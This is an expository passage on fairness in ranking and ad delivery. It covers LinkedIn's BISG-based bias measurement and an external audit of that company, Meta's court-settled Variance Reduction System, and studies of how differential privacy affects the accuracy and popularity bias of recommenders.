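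Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use inferred attributes in a fair ranking algorithm unless the inferences are extremely accurate. Their results are less damaging for LinkedIn's 2018 re-ranking, which covered only gender, than for an extension to race that it might have tried next. Software can guess gender from a first name fairly reliably, but its guesses about race are much worse.

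### BISG: race from a surname and a postcode

For race, LinkedIn chose to measure bias without changing anyone's position. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members had given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Those who answered may differ from those who didn't, so the survey alone could not show how the company's AI treats everyone else.

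They fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from research on healthcare that Meta also uses. It takes a person's surname $s$ and location $g$, and estimates the probability of each race or ethnicity $r$ from US census tables:

$$\Pr(r\mid s,g)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r')}.$$

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and that a certain postcode is home to 1 in 10,000 White Americans and 5 in 10,000 Black Americans. For someone with that name who lives there, the probability of being Black is 0.4 × 5 / (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1), or 77%. Location can outweigh the name, as in an invented example from Badrinarayanan and colleagues where someone called Washington in a Puerto Rican postcode has a 90.5% probability of being Hispanic and an 8.4% probability of being Black.

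The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are spread evenly across the country. This is often untrue. For example, Asian Americans with the surname Kim are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than in most places. BISG also works less well for younger people, possibly because the tables date from 2010. None of its six categories is for people of Middle Eastern descent.

### Measuring bias without a list of people's races

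Badrinarayanan and colleagues set a rule that LinkedIn would not assign a race to anyone. They rejected both guessing race from the affiliations that members express and statistically adjusting the survey for who had answered it. They also rejected storing a table of survey answers with random errors added, partly because it would have attached false labels to real people.

Their solution divides the data between two teams at LinkedIn. The Responsible AI team has member IDs and race probabilities. The product team, which runs the system being tested, has member IDs and results, such as whether the system made an error about each person. The teams run a secure two-party computation, in which each contributes data and neither sees the other's.

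The Responsible AI team first protects the survey answers with differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what others see. It keeps each answer with a probability of about 95% and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random. It uses BISG for people without survey answers. It trims any probability above 82.5%, because 100% would reveal that a record came from the survey.

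Each team then encrypts its member IDs with a secret key and passes them to the other team, which encrypts them again. The order of the two encryptions doesn't matter, so a member who appears in both tables has the same encrypted ID in each. The Responsible AI team matches the rows and deletes the IDs. It now has a table of race probabilities next to encrypted results, and it can't tell which member each row describes.

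The last step relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The Responsible AI team can multiply each encrypted result by a race probability and add up the products without being able to read the results. The product team decrypts only the totals. For group $j$, they give the average

$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_i \Pr(R_i=j)\,v_i}{\sum_i \Pr(R_i=j)},$$

where $v_i$ is the result for person $i$. Suppose three people have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 of being Black, and the system made an error only about the first. The estimated error rate is 0.8/1.2, or 67%, for Black members and 0.2/1.8, or 11%, for everyone else. Each person counts partly towards each group, so nobody needs a single label.

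| Technique | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Double encryption of IDs | The identity behind each matched row | Both teams |
| Ordinary encryption | Each person's race probabilities | The product team |
| Homomorphic encryption | Each person's results | The Responsible AI team |
| Differential privacy and trimming | Each person's survey answer | Anyone comparing the results of many tests |

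Both teams delete individual records and keys when the test ends, and members can opt out. A separate approval process requires a minimum number of people in each test and forbids repeating a test with only a few people changed, since comparing the two results could reveal information about those few people.

These measures protect members from a leak or from misuse by one team. They protect members less from LinkedIn itself, which employs both teams and could change the rules, so members still have to trust the company to keep the two sets of data apart.

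### What the privacy costs in accuracy

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished system, which LinkedIn now uses on its ranking systems. The researchers tested the encryption on artificial data from 40,000 searches with known answers, and every result was within 0.0003 of the correct value.

Differential privacy also distorts little of the data. LinkedIn uses an epsilon of 4.5, which changes 5.26% of survey answers. Only 6% of American members answered the survey, so this affects about 0.3% of all American members. The distortion is small partly because the privacy guarantee is weak. An epsilon of 4.5 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 90, and Osoba and colleagues accept that this would be high if differential privacy were the only protection.

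Most of the inaccuracy comes from BISG. Many people's race is hard to infer from their names and locations, so they count almost equally towards every group, which pulls the measured differences towards zero. The system's confidence intervals, which show the range of values consistent with the data, don't account for this error. LinkedIn could reduce it by collecting more data about race, but that would bring back the privacy problem the system was meant to avoid. The encryption also made testing and debugging take at least ten times as much effort as for an ordinary program.

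Osoba and colleagues report results for two unnamed ranking systems. The first ranks members. They treated Black, Hispanic and Native American members as one group and compared them with everyone else, looking at people in adjacent positions in the ranking. If the lower-ranked person was regularly the more relevant, the system would be ranking that person's group too low. They found no significant sign of this in the top six positions. The second system recommends items to members, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly between the six racial and ethnic groups.

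This is fairly weak evidence that the systems are fair. BISG makes real differences look smaller, and the test counts a difference as a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. This is lenient because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The sample was also unusual. It left out residents of some states because of local privacy laws, and in the second test every group's recommendations scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data.

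The approach avoids the harm that Ghosh and colleagues found. If BISG is wrong about someone's race, the error slightly distorts an average but doesn't change that person's place in the search results. However, the system can only detect a problem, and LinkedIn would have to correct it in some way that doesn't depend on guessing each person's race.

### An audit from outside

All of these results come from LinkedIn's own staff. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues (AAAI 2026), examined the recruiter search without the company's permission or knowledge. The researchers used Recruiter Lite, at $170 a month, because the full version of Recruiter costs many thousands of dollars a year and is available only to established companies.

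Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York and collected the rankings of about 26,000 people. They inferred gender from first names and checked 5,700 of these labels by hand against full names and photographs; 95% matched. For the main analysis, they used searches based on real job advertisements and narrow enough to return at most 1,000 people, so that they could compare the top of each list with the whole list.

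In nearly every search, women had less than their share of the first 25 places, but the gap almost disappeared after about 75 places. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, average MinSkew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's −0.011 at every tested cut-off from 25 to 100 places. Women were always the worse-off group in these searches.

The auditors also repeated searches over five days. Women who appeared in the first 25 or 50 places were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of them on a later day. LinkedIn's rule applies to each search separately, so it does not prevent this. The auditors could not tell whether people dropped out because they had found a job or because the software had reordered the list.

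Behzad and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn still adjusts its results by gender. That inference seems doubtful, because the gap must shrink in any ranking as the top places counted grow to include most of the list. Several lists had fewer than 200 people, and the shortest of the eight most complete had 111. The noticeable changes in skew at the 25th, 50th and 75th places, where pages end, may be better evidence.

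The shortage of women at the top also does not show that LinkedIn has switched off the re-ranking. DetGreedy allows any group to be short by up to one person, and in the example above it put two men first. At 25 places, a shortage of one person is a gap of up to 4 percentage points. The auditors corrected for the skew that even the fairest possible order would have, but DetGreedy does not aim for that order. They describe DetGreedy as never comparing scores across groups, but it does so whenever no group needs a place to meet its minimum, which can consistently put women lower in the ranking.

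Two other limits make the comparison with LinkedIn's figures harder. Recruiter Lite hides people who are too distant from the user's own contacts, so the auditors may have seen different lists from the ones LinkedIn balanced. LinkedIn's gender labels may also differ from the auditors' labels. Neither limit matters much to a Recruiter Lite user, who cannot contact the hidden people anyway and sees fewer women near the top. The findings on race are less certain because the auditors inferred race from names alone. Even with just two categories, their labels agreed with human judgement only 72% of the time.

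LinkedIn does not appear to have replied publicly. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, the company had said it would explore audits by "vetted external expert groups". Such a group could settle much of this if it had access to LinkedIn's labels and complete lists.

### Is the re-ranking still in use?

LinkedIn's public statements do not settle the question. The most recent one to mention representative results seems to be from 2022, when the company introduced Diversity Nudges, which alert recruiters when a search is unbalanced between men and women. In *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*, the company wrote that it had always done its best "to provide representative results" in Recruiter. This suggests the re-ranking was still running four years after its launch, though the statement does not mention the algorithm.

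The papers of 2024 and 2026 describe how LinkedIn measures racial bias but do not say whether it still re-ranks by gender. Behzad and colleagues had to rely on the 2019 description and acknowledge that the system may have changed since. A woman who appears on the second page of a recruiter's results therefore cannot find out whether LinkedIn adjusted her position or what gender it assumed her to be.

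## Meta's housing, job and credit advertisements: fairness under a legal settlement

LinkedIn measures racial bias in its rankings but does not change anyone's position because of race. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further in January 2023, when it began using people's sex and estimated race to adjust who sees housing advertisements. It made this change to settle a discrimination case with the US government, so a court could enforce the fairness targets, which is unusual.

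### An auction that ranks advertisements

When someone scrolling through Facebook reaches an advertising space, Meta's software gathers the ads that could fill it, ranks them and shows the winner. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}.$$

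The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta bids for each user on their behalf.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to everyone in a city. The bid is $10 a click, quality adds $0.10, and the model predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click. The ad is then worth $0.40 for a woman and $0.30 for a man. If the best rival ad is worth $0.35 for everyone, women see the landlord's ad and men see the rival ad. The landlord excluded nobody, but a difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates keeps the ad from all men. In practice, predictions and rival ads vary from person to person, so the audience is usually skewed towards one sex rather than limited to it.

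The system ranks ads, but the fairness problem concerns the users, who may never learn that a flat or a job was available.

### Showing the skew from outside

Outsiders cannot see Meta's predictions, but they can test its ad delivery by buying ads. Imana and colleagues summarise a method that Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed in 2019. The auditor gives two different ads the same targeting, so any difference in who sees them must come from the platform. This method showed that delivery was skewed by both sex and race. Later audits found skews in job and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law.

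Meta reports location to advertisers but not race. Auditors therefore measure race indirectly, using North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build audiences in which a person's location indicates their race.

In their own tests, Imana and colleagues ran ads for a hair product, golf, two educational institutions, insurance and financial products, targeting audiences with equal numbers of Black and White people. Without any correction, the racial mix of the people who saw the ads differed from the expected mix by more than 10 percentage points in all 18 tests. The gap by sex was much smaller, at under 5 points in 15 of the 18 tests.

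### The 2022 settlement

Nearly six years before the settlement, ProPublica had revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. The US housing department filed a complaint in 2018. In 2019, Meta settled a separate case with the National Fair Housing Alliance by removing targeting options related to protected characteristics and modifying a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. An outside audit later found that the modified tool was still biased.

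The U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta in June 2022 over its delivery algorithms as well as its ad targeting. The department alleged that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms affected groups differently. Meta denied any wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using the similar-customers tool for housing ads, keep the limits on targeting, train staff in fair housing law and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty available. Meta also had to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

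The complaint covered seven protected characteristics, including religion and disability, but the system had to address only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. The agreement would have lapsed within months unless the two sides agreed on numerical targets. They did so in January 2023, which extended the agreement to 27 June 2026.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

**Measuring the gap.** An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw, so frequent users count more. The system compares each group's share of this weighted audience, $e_g$, with its share of the ad's impressions, $d_g$, where an impression is one showing of the ad to one person. The "variance" in the system's name is the gap between the two, not the statistical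 quantity:

$$\text{variance}=\tfrac12\sum_g |e_g-d_g| .$$

This is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience.

**Estimating race.** Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race with BISG, the surname-and-location method that LinkedIn also uses. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at Meta, explains the process. The system collects the surnames and postcodes of people who saw an ad until it has a batch of a set size. It then estimates how many belong to each of four groups (Black, Hispanic, White and other), adds random noise for differential privacy, adds the result to a running total and clears the batch. After 100 batches, the count is about 100 times as large but the typical error from the noise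 is only 10 times as large, so the estimates for a widely shown ad are fairly precise.

A learned controller determines whether to raise an ad's ranking for a particular user. Its inputs are the direction of the latest gap and a numerical summary of the user's behaviour, which Meta computes from data that excludes sex, race and anything derived from them. During training, the controller gains a point for each impression that goes to an under-served group and loses one for each that goes to an over-served group, but it receives only the noisy total for each batch. If men are under-served and a batch of ten impressions reaches seven men and three women, the total is +4 before noise. Over many batches, the controller learns which kinds of user behaviour are associated with a higher score.

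The system can only succeed if people's behaviour is related to their sex and race, so in practice the summary of that behaviour is a proxy for both. The design protects people by keeping racial labels out of their records, unlike LinkedIn's re-ranking, which needed a gender for each candidate. But people still see different ads partly because of their probable race.

**Changing the bid.** One controller handles sex and another handles race, and the system raises the bid only if both signal an increase. It does so by multiplying the bid by a fixed number, which would have moved a housing ad to the top in about 40% of past auctions. The version that worked better also lowers the bid in all other cases.

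In the landlord's auction, a multiplier of 1.5 for a man makes the ad worth 1.5 × $0.20 + $0.10 = $0.40, which beats the rival's $0.35. A multiplier of 0.8 for a woman makes it worth $0.26, so it loses. Suppose 400 women and 600 men are eligible, and in the past month each woman saw 150 ads and each man 100. Weighted by ads seen, each group is half the eligible audience, and the gap changes as follows.

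| Impressions of the landlord's ad | To women | To men | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000, before adjustment | 650 | 350 | 15% |
| Next 1,000, with adjustment | 430 | 570 | 7%, the other way |
| All 2,000 | 1,080 | 920 | 4% |

Meta tested the system on live ads for two weeks. The version that could both raise and lower bids reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

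### Targets and reported results

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance below a limit, so not every ad had to be balanced. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists the targets, which rose in three stages. The last column shows coverage from May to August 2024, from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as the reviewer.

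| Ads included | Variance limit | April 2023 target | August 2023 target | December 2023 target | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% | 82.6 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| | Sex, 5% | 73.2 | 79.1 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| | Race, 10% | 72.2 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| | Race, 5% | 54.3 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 68.8 |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% | 80.6 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
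| | Sex, 5% | 68.5 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 86.3 |
| | Race, 10% | 69.7 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 83.8 |
| | Race, 5% | 48.5 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 64.0 |

Meta beat every target, but about one in seven of the larger ads still had a racial gap above 10%, and nearly a third had one above 5%.

Meta could also meet the targets with results that few people would call fair. Imana and colleagues point out that if the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. They would count people reached instead of impressions.

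Coverage also gives an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues examined how much this could matter using 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The final target for race lets 19% of larger ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. This case is hypothetical. In Guidehouse's results, ads with over 1,000 impressions did slightly better than the wider set on all four measures, but that threshold is too low to show much about the biggest campaigns.

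### Who paid for the correction

Imana and colleagues had only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice for 24 hours with a budget of $20, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. None of the ads was for housing, because running a housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules. The two versions went to separate but similar audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Six ads, two attributes and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

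With the system on, the racial gap fell below 10% in all 18 tests and below 5% in 15. But the researchers could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up by averaging the delivery of the ads that had the system on. Those ads were therefore bound to be close to the baseline on average. The tests do show that very different ads, from golf to hair products, reached audiences with similar racial mixes once the system was on.

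The effect on advertisers is easier to measure. The corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Because the budget was fixed, these figures largely measure the same loss. Meta uses the advertiser's money to raise bids for some users, and the advertiser never sees the adjustment or its effect on price.

Users also lost out. The researchers examined six tests of the hair product ad, which skews towards Black women, and in four of them the corrected ad reached fewer people in both of the groups being compared. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off, with no gain for the other group, is called levelling down. Six low-budget, one-day tests of one ad cannot show how often this happens with real housing ads, but the targets do not prevent it.

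To test whether the loss was avoidable, Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. The result suggests that a cheaper correction exists. But ordinary advertisers rarely know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to sort people by inferred race, as the researchers suggest it could. That would reduce the privacy of the current design and come close to the classification of users that the government objected to.

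### Jobs, credit and Meta's position

The settlement covered only housing. Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022) reports that Meta's civil rights chief said the company would also use the new delivery system for employment and credit ads. Meta later did so voluntarily, without public targets.

Imana and colleagues tested this extension with the hair product ad on three audiences. Black users received 60–65% of impressions with no label, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the employment or credit label. The gap stayed above 10% under both voluntary labels. This contrast suggests that Meta applied the system more strictly where it had a legal obligation, although one ad is a narrow basis for judging two categories.

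Meta (2023) wrote when it announced the system that approaches to fairness were still evolving and that it could not wait for a consensus. Its engineers argue that the eligible audience is a suitable baseline because the ranking algorithm does not influence it and Meta's policies already restrict discriminatory targeting. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta called the reviewer's first finding of compliance an important step towards fairness and equity in its ads.

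### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm. Every four months, Meta gave Guidehouse impression counts for each housing ad, broken down by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse recalculated coverage and found no difference from Meta's figures. The recalculation confirmed Meta's arithmetic but would not have revealed errors in the counts.

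Imana and colleagues describe the check as little more than this recalculation, which seems slightly unfair, because Guidehouse also created artificial data to test how Meta samples the eligible audience, estimates race and adds noise. It found that coverage was sensitive to the probability threshold BISG uses to assign someone to a race, and that noise could make some ads with few impressions look more balanced than they were. It judged Meta's choices reasonable and calculated that the problems in the real data were too small to turn a pass into a failure. But it bought no test ads and received no information about costs, so it could not have discovered the loss of reach.

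The public can read Guidehouse's methods, its reservations and the coverage percentages. The percentages do not show which group an unbalanced ad under-served, or whether the ad was for a spare room or a large housing development. The agreement let Meta mark information as confidential, and Guidehouse could then share it only with the government. A tenant who suspects that Meta withheld an ad therefore cannot learn about that ad from the reports, although anyone can search Meta's public library for active housing ads.

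### After June 2026

The public record does not show whether the system still runs. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists five reviewer reports, the last covering mid-2024. Reports on five more four-month periods should have followed before the agreement's end date of 27 June 2026. The page lists none of them and mentions no extension.

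The agreement's requirements and the court's power to enforce them lasted only for its term, and extending it would have required a joint request to the court. Without an extension, Meta could lawfully have switched the system off or loosened its limits after that date without telling anyone. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government's promise not to sue over the same practices also lasted only for the term. But evidence from the earlier years may be harder to obtain, because Meta had to keep the data it gave the reviewer only while the agreement was in force.

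## Experiments that measure privacy, accuracy and fairness together

LinkedIn and Meta use differential privacy to protect the data about race that they need to check or correct a ranking. Differential privacy can also add noise to the data from which a recommender learns people's tastes, and then the noise affects what every user sees. Researchers can study this effect on public datasets by training the same model many times with different amounts of noise and measuring accuracy and fairness each time, which no outside auditor of LinkedIn or Meta could do.

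### Where the noise enters

In the local model of differential privacy, each user's device adds noise to the data before sending it. In private training, the operator collects the true records and adds noise during training. Adding noise only to the finished lists is less practical, because each new list reveals a little more about the records, so the noise has to grow with the number of lists.

The usual local method for yes-or-no data is randomised response. For each film, the device tells the truth about whether the user liked it with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, and otherwise reports the opposite. If epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1, that probability is 0.75. Any single report may be false, but the operator knows how often this happens and can correct for it on average. If a share $p$ of users like a film, the expected share of "yes" reports is

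$$y=0.75\,p+0.25\,(1-p)=0.25+0.5\,p,$$

so the operator estimates $p$ as $2y-0.5$. With 1,000 users, the number of "yes" reports has a standard error of $\sqrt{1000\times0.75\times0.25}$, or about 14, whatever the film. After the correction, this becomes an error of 2.7 percentage points.

| Film | Users who like it | Expected "yes" reports | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 200 | 350 | 20%, give or take 2.7 points |
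| Niche | 10 | 255 | 1%, give or take 2.7 points |
| Liked by nobody | 0 | 250 | 0%, give or take 2.7 points |

The operator can rely on the estimate for the popular film, which will usually fall between 17% and 23%. For the niche film, the error is nearly three times the true figure, and the estimate will be below zero about a third of the time. The operator would need 120,000 users to reduce the error to a quarter of a percentage point. Recommenders also have to learn which films appeal to the same people, and even fewer users like both of two niche films. A noisy recommender may therefore identify roughly which films are popular but give little indication of who likes the others.

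The usual method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD). Ordinary training adjusts a model in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of $B$ ratings and calculates a gradient $g_i$ for each, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters to predict that rating better. DPSGD shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, so that no single rating can change the model much, and then adds random noise to the average:

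$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\text{noise}.$$

For example, if the limit on gradient length is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8). Niche items are at a disadvantage here too. If a film accounts for one rating in 10,000, it appears in a batch of 256 ratings only about once every 39 steps, but the noise normally changes its parameters at every step.

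### Four recommenders and two kinds of noise

*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) compares randomised response and DPSGD on four recommenders. Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes each user and item by a few numbers and combines them to predict a rating. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) uses similar descriptions but learns to rank items a user chose above items the user did not choose. Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) adds a small neural network. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a user's whole history and tries to reconstruct it.

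They trained these models on MovieLens film ratings and Yelp reviews of businesses in Arizona, leaving out ratings below three stars. In the remaining data, the average film had about 256 ratings and the average business about 25. They used ten noise levels and repeated most set-ups two to six times, which took about 64,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Their accuracy score is the discounted utility of the first ten recommendations divided by the highest possible value, so 1 is perfect.

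They also measured popularity bias, which is a tendency to recommend popular items more than users' own tastes justify. Popularity lift compares the average popularity of the items a group of users is shown with that of the items in their own histories:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{popularity of recommendations}-\text{popularity of histories}}{\text{popularity of histories}}.$$

If a group's past choices appealed to 10% of all users on average and its recommendations appeal to 15%, the lift is 0.5. Parsarad and Wagner counted the top 20% of items as popular. They called users "niche" if popular items made up less than half of their history, and "blockbuster" if popular items made up more than 85%.

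Stronger privacy lowered accuracy in almost every case. NCF lost the least, less than 10% under DPSGD at an epsilon of about 1, and on MovieLens it still scored about 0.6 at an epsilon of 0.1. Nearly all of the loss was on the most popular 20% of items. Accuracy on the rest was low even without noise, so it had little room to fall. Niche users got the least accurate recommendations from every model on both datasets.

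The effect on popularity bias depended on the kind of noise and the model. Randomised response left popularity lift close to its original, positive level. Strong DPSGD noise often pushed it below zero, so users saw items less popular than those they had chosen themselves.

| Model | Accuracy | Where the pattern breaks |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | Small loss under DPSGD | DPSGD narrows the range of items recommended, and lift rises above the original level when privacy is weak |
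| BPR | About 0.4 under DPSGD at epsilons from 1 to 10 | The range of items widens on MovieLens at every privacy level |
| SVD | Better with randomised response than with DPSGD on both datasets | DPSGD widens the range of items on MovieLens, but lift for niche users exceeds 2.5 when privacy is weak |
| VAE | Most sensitive to noise | It fails on Yelp even without noise |

On Yelp, NCF's recommendations also matched the mix of business types in people's histories far worse than those of any other model, especially for niche users. NCF had probably achieved its high accuracy by favouring popular businesses.

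Parsarad and Wagner attribute the apparent improvement in fairness under DPSGD to lost accuracy, since a model that can no longer distinguish popular items from unpopular ones recommends them more evenly. This is easy to miss with their measure of fairness to items, which subtracts unpopular items' share of the recommendations from popular items' share and treats zero as fair. Popular items make up only a fifth of the catalogue, so a recommender that chose at random would score about 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The negative scores under DPSGD are what one would expect from a model that is becoming more random.

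The experiment also can't show which method is better at a given level of privacy. Parsarad and Wagner warn that the same epsilon may not give the same protection in both. Randomised response also hides the data from the operator, while DPSGD requires trusting the operator with them. The guarantee covers only single ratings. The average MovieLens user in the study has 138 ratings, so an epsilon of 1 per rating could weaken to 138 for the whole history, which gives no protection.

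They advise trying a moderate epsilon, between 1 and 10, and correcting for bias afterwards. Re-ranking the output of a private model causes no further privacy loss if the re-ranking does not use private data. The operator must choose the items to re-rank carefully, because a shortlist drawn from a user's true history can reveal that history.

### Why other studies found more popularity bias

An earlier study, *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2024), found that randomised response made popularity bias much worse. It tested three models, including a variational autoencoder, on films, music and groceries. At an epsilon of 0.1, the share of relevant items that the models found fell by at least 37% for films, 48% for music and 57% for groceries, while the average popularity of the recommendations rose by at least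 20%, 47% and 133%, respectively.

Users with niche tastes generally suffered most. Without noise, one model recommended these users films that were 42% more popular than the films in their histories. At an epsilon of 1, the recommended films were 116% more popular. For users with mainstream tastes, the figure rose only from 53% to 73%. Müllner and colleagues call this a "poor get poorer" effect, although it did not hold for one model on the music data.

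The disagreement is surprising because the two studies used much the same kind of noise and the same source of film ratings. Tuning may be one reason, since Parsarad and Wagner chose new training settings for each kind of noise, while Müllner and colleagues kept the settings that worked best on data without noise. The studies also differed in their data-cleaning rules and most of their models, and neither isolated the cause.

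Müllner and colleagues also took a shortcut that seems to weaken the privacy. The average MovieLens user in their data liked 95 of 3,533 films. At an epsilon of ln 3, full randomised response would keep about 71 of those likes and add about 860 false ones. To save computing time, they considered only one unliked film for each liked one, which would add only about 24 false likes. Someone who saw a film in the altered history could then be 75% sure that the user really liked it. An epsilon of ln 3 allows the odds of a like to triple at most, which would limit that confidence to about 8%. If the sampling worked as they describe, noise that met the privacy guarantee would have reduced accuracy more.

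None of these results clearly improves privacy, accuracy and fairness together. Two of Müllner and colleagues' models became slightly more accurate at recommending films when they added a little noise, perhaps because the noise stopped the models from learning chance patterns. In one of these models, the gap in popularity lift between niche and mainstream users also narrowed slightly, from 0.612 to 0.604 at an epsilon of 5. But the gap narrowed only because lift rose for both groups, and rose more for mainstream users.

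Federated learning is another way to protect privacy. Each person's device trains a model on that person's data and shares only the resulting changes to the model, sometimes with noise added. Federated learning can also create a new inequality between users. In *Graph Federated Learning for Personalized Privacy Recommendation* (2025), people who made their data public generally got better recommendations than people who kept it private. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that training can also leave out people with weak devices or unusual tastes, and that most research on federated recommendation has overlooked fairness.

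### What a Gini score means

Many studies of fairness to individual items use the Gini index of exposure. Here, exposure simply means the number of times an item appears in anyone's recommendations. If $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the counts for $n$ items, from lowest to highest, the index is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}.$$

Suppose a service has five films and recommends two different films to each of five users, which makes ten recommendations in all.

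| How often each film appears | Gini |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 3, 5 | 0.48 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.80 |

A score of 0.48 is more unequal than it may look, because it is 80% of the achievable maximum of 0.60. The formula allows scores up to 0.8 for five films, but the last row is impossible because each user sees two different films. A score of zero can also be impossible. With four users there are eight recommendations, which five films cannot share equally, so the lowest possible score is 0.15. Rampisela calls this defect non-realisability and corrects it by rescaling each measure to its achievable range.

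Other measures also have defects. Coverage, the share of items that appear at least once, ignores how often each item appears. It is 80% for the second row of the table, and would still be 80% if the films appeared 0, 2, 2, 3 and 3 times. Entropy, which measures how evenly exposure is spread, requires the logarithm of each film's share, which is undefined when that share is zero. The fraction of satisfied items is the proportion that receive at least an equal share of the recommendations, rounded down. If the service had 12 films and ten recommendations, that equal share would round down to zero, and even a film that was never recommended would count as satisfied.

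Defects in fairness measures can change a study's conclusion. Rampisela describes two measures, both running from 0 (fairest) to 1, that researchers applied to the same systems. One gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1, so the systems looked either almost perfectly fair or quite unfair. Most measures of individual fairness also ignore whether the individuals are similar, although the usual definition depends on similarity.

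Recommendations can have a low Gini score without being relevant. A service that picked films at random would score well, so anyone who studies noise needs to consider fairness and relevance together.

### Distance to the Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* tests a method that scores a recommender by its distance from such a frontier.

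The software draws the frontier from held-out data that show what each user liked. It starts with the most relevant lists possible, then repeatedly replaces the most exposed item in a user's list with one of the least exposed, and records relevance and fairness after each change. The evaluator picks a reference point on this curve, usually halfway along. A recommender is scored by the straight-line distance from its relevance and fairness to that point, and a shorter distance is better.

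Rampisela and colleagues argue for measuring distance to a reference point mainly because simple averages can mislead. In their example, model A is the fairest of three, B is the most relevant, and C is reasonably good at both. A has the highest average (0.55, against 0.50 for C), but C is much closer to the reference point (a distance of 0.38, against 0.58 for A). Straight-line distance squares each shortfall, so one large shortfall counts for more than two moderate ones.

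The test covered 16 combinations of recommender and re-ranking method on each of six datasets. The combination with the most relevant recommendations was never the fairest. On Last.fm music data, the most accurate recommender scored 0.261 for accuracy and 0.872 on the Gini index. Cautious re-ranking changed these scores to 0.252 and 0.840, and more aggressive re-ranking changed them to 0.170 and 0.748.

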